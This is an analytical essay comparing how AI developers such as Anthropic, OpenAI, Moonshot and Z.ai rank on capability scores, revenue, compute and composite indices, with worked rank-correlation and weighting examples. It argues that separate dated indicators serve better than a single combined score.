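In September 2026 Moonshot was 5.2 ECI points behind Anthropic, or about four and a half months at the recent pace of progress. Its revenue was 14 to 20 months behind. Moonshot had a run rate of about $1 billion at some point between March and August 2026, a level Anthropic had reached at the start of 2025.

Part of this mismatch comes from the index. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete about half the time. If that still holds, Anthropic's model could handle tasks about twice as long as Moonshot's, and customers might pay a great deal for that. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Artificial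 Analysis's main index, a different benchmark composite, does show a large gap. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts Moonshot's newest model 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index, where Fable 5.2 leads with 65.

Revenue definitions also make the comparison uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that Z.ai earned 724 million yuan ($104.8 million) in 2025. Anthropic's revenue that year was 44 times as large. But Z.ai's run rate in January 2026 was $74 million, and Anthropic's at about that time was 122 times as large. A fast-growing company's run rate should be above its previous year's revenue, so Z.ai's probably left out one-off installations for customers, which made up most of its sales in 2025. By the summer, when API sales dominated, Anthropic's run rate was 36 to 41 times Z.ai's.

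None of these corrections comes close to explaining a 40-fold or 65-fold gap. Low prices and outside hosts explain more of it, and they also explain why Chinese models do so well on OpenRouter. Fortune found that at one point in mid-July 2026, Chinese companies had the top five models there and six of the top ten. Three of those companies, Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax, aren't in the table above, so even the choice of developers to compare depends on which measure one starts from.

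Token counts can also put a company with no leading model of its own near the top. Fireworks, a start-up that runs open-weight models, was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was about twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. A ranking by whose models people use would instead credit most of those tokens to the models' developers.

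The measures disagree here because they measure different kinds of power. Moonshot and DeepSeek strongly influence which models programmers build with, but they earn comparatively little from that use and can't cut off people who run the models elsewhere. Better data would make both figures more precise but probably wouldn't make the rankings agree.

### Rank correlation

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. The most common version, Spearman's, runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. To calculate it, rank the developers on each measure, take the difference *d* between each developer's two ranks, and square it. For *n* developers without ties,

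ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates for December 2025 are well suited to a side-by-side comparison because they have the same date and both include intervals. Five developers have both a score and a compute estimate.

| Developer | ECI | Rank | Compute, million H100e | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 154.0 | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 152.0 | 2 | 1.74 | 1 | 1 |
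| Anthropic | 149.9 | 3 | 1.19 | 3 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 147.4 | 4 | 0.62 | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 132.7 | 5 | 1.00 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.8

This apparently strong agreement depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) calls the compute estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta especially uncertain, and DeepMind's 90% interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e. If DeepMind had 1.8 million, it would move ahead of OpenAI and ρ would be 0.9. If it had 1.1 million, it would fall behind Anthropic and ρ would be 0.6. Both values are inside the interval, and each changes only one of the ten numbers.

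Five developers are also too few to rule out luck. Of the 120 ways to order them, 8 (7%) would give a correlation of at least 0.8 with any fixed ranking, and 21 (18%) would give at least 0.6. Epoch AI picked the American developers with the most compute, so the five aren't a random sample either. A Chinese developer with a good model and few chips would probably lower the correlation, but no compute estimate exists for such a developer.

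The results also depend on the date. Meta came last on the ECI in December because its best model was still Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025. A year after that release, Epoch AI scored Meta's new Muse Spark at about 154.6. The data on these five developers don't establish that Meta's chips were an early sign of this improvement, or that compute predicts later scores. Pairing the December compute estimates with the September 2026 scores lowers ρ to 0.6, mainly because Anthropic rose from third to first.

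Even two measures of the same thing can rank developers differently. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked seven developers on its own benchmark index in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. That order has a correlation of only 0.57 with the ECI order from three days earlier. Newer models explain some of the difference, but a correlation of 0.8 between capability and compute isn't very informative when two capability indexes can differ so much.

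Ranks also leave out the size of the gaps between developers. For the six developers that have both a September ECI score and a revenue figure in Rhodium Group's study, the rank correlation (ρ) between the two is 0.71. OpenAI is second on revenue and earns about 17 times as much as Alibaba, which is third, but ρ would be the same if OpenAI earned only 1% more than Alibaba.

### PitchBook's ranking of five companies

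Some analysts have tried to combine several measures into one ranking. In late February 2026, Rolfes scored five private companies from 1 to 10 on five dimensions and took a weighted average of each company's scores. The companies included Databricks, which mainly sells data software, and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had no revenue.

| Company | Capital efficiency (20%) | Revenue quality (25%) | Computing independence (15%) | Governance (20%) | Lasting advantages (20%) | Total |
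|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7.4 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |
| SSI | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2.3 |

Capital efficiency starts from annual revenue divided by the money a company has raised. Revenue quality covers things like how long customers stay and whether they spend more over time. Computing independence is freedom from cloud suppliers, and the governance score reflects how easily a company could go public, merge or raise money. Anthropic's total is

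0.20 × 7 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.20 × 7 + 0.20 × 8 = 7.4

Rolfes tried three other sets of weights, got the same order each time, and took this stability as support for the framework. The support is weaker than it seems, because no choice of weights could put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic or Anthropic ahead of Databricks. Databricks scores at least as high as Anthropic on all five dimensions, and so does Anthropic compared with OpenAI.

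The order of xAI and OpenAI depends on the weights. xAI is ahead mostly because it scores 9 for owning its chips, while OpenAI scores 5. One could reasonably drop that dimension, since OpenAI and Anthropic became the leading developers while renting nearly all their compute. Without it, and with the other four weights in the same proportions, OpenAI scores 4.76 and xAI 4.71.

The choice of dimensions matters more than the weights, and none of the dimensions measures a company's size. When OpenAI raised $110 billion in February, its ratio of revenue to capital raised fell from 0.31 to 0.11 and its total score dropped by 0.4 points. An investor worried about overpaying may well want a score that works this way, but for a measure of power it moved in the wrong direction, because the money let OpenAI buy far more compute.

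PitchBook's purpose also explains why Google and Meta are missing. An investor can't buy shares in Gemini alone, and Rolfes suggests that such a business may be only 5% to 10% of Google's value. A ranking of powerful AI developers would have to include both companies.

### Parekh's scoreboard

The newsletter writer Michael Parekh published a simpler comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI in *AI* on 26 November 2026. Parekh (2026) lists five items without giving them weights and concludes that the companies are "neck and neck".

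| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | about 174 | about 174 |
| Run-rate revenue | $81 billion | about $70 billion |
| Compute commitments | about $895 billion | about $750 billion |
| Company value | about $1.2 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Top list price | $40 | $40 |

The revenue figures aren't on the same basis, because Anthropic had already reached $81 billion, while Parekh thought OpenAI was heading for $70 billion. Using the $50 billion reported for OpenAI eight days later increases Anthropic's revenue lead from 16% to 62%.

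The commitment figures are no more reliable. In September, Parekh put Anthropic's commitments at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, so the order reversed in eleven weeks. OpenAI's figure was the same both times, which suggests it was an old total. The two valuations are also hard to compare, because one is a stock-market price and the other comes from a private funding round. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since lowered the valuation it is seeking.

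A composite with explicit weights shows how fragile any verdict on the two companies is. One way to build it is to divide Anthropic's figure by OpenAI's for each indicator and take a weighted geometric mean of the ratios:

score = (r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × r₃^w₃)^(1 ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + w₃))

A ratio above 1 means Anthropic is ahead. The ratio is 1 for the ECI, 1.62 for run-rate revenue (81 ÷ 50) and 0.62 for compute spending in 2026 (31 ÷ 50).

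| Weights for ECI, revenue and compute spending | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | level |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1.13 | Anthropic ahead by 13% |
| 1, 1, 2 | 0.89 | OpenAI ahead by 13% |

All three sets of weights are defensible. Someone who cares about what customers pay for would give more weight to revenue, and someone who cares about who can train the next model would give more to compute. So the ranking depends on a choice of weights that can't be made from the data alone.

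### One score or several

A single score still has advantages. If a regulator publishes six indicators and no rule for combining them, every company can point to the one that makes it look best, or smallest if it wants to avoid regulation. Whoever builds a single score has to state how much each indicator counts. Averaging several indicators of the same thing can also cancel their errors if those errors are independent, which is why the ECI is more reliable than most of the benchmarks in it.

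The ECI's weights come from the test results themselves, an advantage that a score for power would lack. Nobody can estimate weights for power that way from a table with ten developers and 25 empty cells.

Adding the indicators together would also count some things twice. Revenue pays for compute, compute produces tokens, and investors' valuations respond to both, so the total would mostly measure one kind of success. A high number on one indicator would also offset a low number on another, even when it can't in practice. For example, a hundred million more users don't help a developer that has no chips to serve them.

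I think separate indicators, each with its date and scope, are a better default than a composite score. A composite makes sense when a narrow question determines the weights. The question can even determine whether a measure raises or lowers the score. Heavy use should raise a developer's score if the question is whose failure would disrupt the most people's work, but lower it if the question is who could start the largest training run next month, because serving those users occupies chips.
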